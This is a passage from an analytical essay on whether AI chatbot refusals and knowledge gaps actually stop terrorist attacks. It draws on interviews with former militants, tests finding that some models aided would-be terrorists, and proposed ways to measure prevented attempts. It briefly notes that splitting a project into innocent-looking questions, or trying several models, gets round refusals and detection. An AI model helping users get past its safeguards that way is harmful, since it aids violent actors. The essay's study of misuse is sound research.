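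Interviews can reach people whom no developer or prosecutor has caught. *The handler was the app* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival group about their use of AI, in 57 sessions. In one account, fighters captured a base after a chatbot had advised them on a difficult manoeuvre. This is evidence that they used the chatbot's answer, and there is no such evidence for Las Vegas or Palm Springs. But mechanics had also adapted the vehicles, and the riders had practised until they stopped falling. The chatbot's advice may have been one necessary part of the success, or the mechanics might have worked it out themselves. The evidence is also self-reported, and former members may exaggerate or misremember.

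### Attempts that nobody sees

All of these attacks took place, so they raise the question of whether the attackers needed the model's knowledge. To find out whether a gap in a model's knowledge prevented an attack, investigators need to study failed attempts. Most of these leave no public trace, because a person who gets a useless answer and gives up doesn't commit a crime that anyone will notice.

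Developers' threat reports cover some of these people, but only the ones the developers detected. Someone who states a violent aim is easier to detect than someone who splits a project into innocent-looking questions. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in any developer's records. Detected users may therefore be less careful than the rest, and careless users are probably also more likely to fail.

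Even complete records from one developer would not show what happened next. Suppose a model refuses to name the solvent to 100 people:

| What happens after the refusal | People | Did the refusal prevent a success? |
|---|---|---|
| They were only curious and drop the subject | 60 | No |
| They find the answer elsewhere and finish | 10 | No |
| They find the answer elsewhere and fail | 15 | No |
| They give up, but would have failed anyway | 12 | No |
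| They give up, and would have finished | 3 | Yes |

The 100 refusals prevented only three successes, but a developer who sees them might count 100 prevented attempts. The chat logs may look the same in all five rows. The same problem arises when a model answers "I don't know", so a long list of questions it couldn't answer doesn't show how many people its ignorance stopped.

Other models make it easier to get round a refusal. ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, in which a third of 27 models gave answers the testers judged helpful to terrorists. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) adds that getting such answers depends on asking in the right way. If nine of the 27 would help, a person refused by one of the others would have a 74% chance of finding help by trying three more at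 random. Real users don't choose at random, and the most popular models may be stricter. But Juelich's interviewees had used several chatbots, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026) reports her finding that safety filters did not reliably stop them.

### Data that would help

After a serious attack, developers could preserve the full conversation, including the model's answers, and give it to an independent investigator who can consult experts in confidence. The investigator could publish answers to the six questions without repeating anything dangerous. For comparison, investigators would have to fill in the same form for plots that did not involve AI and for plots that failed, and record the last completed step in each. They would still have to account for the chance that police use chat logs to catch people, which would make AI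 look more common among failed plots than it is.

Two separate lists of suspects can give a rough estimate of how many people are misusing a model undetected. Suppose a developer detects 60 people who are misusing its model for some purpose, police independently identify 20 such users, and 6 people are on both lists. The developer has found 6 of the 20 people police know about, or 30%. If it has found 30% of all such users, there are about 200 in total, and 126 of them are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if the developer passes names to the police, because the lists will then overlap more than they would by chance.

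Developers could also share limited data about what refused users do next, though following people from one service to another would intrude on their privacy. An experiment with volunteers would avoid most of this problem. Researchers could give the volunteers the pigment project, have the model refuse to name the solvent to a random half, and record for several weeks where the volunteers look for the answer and whether they finish. The results would show how often a refusal stops an ordinary novice, which is probably more often than it stops someone determined to do harm.
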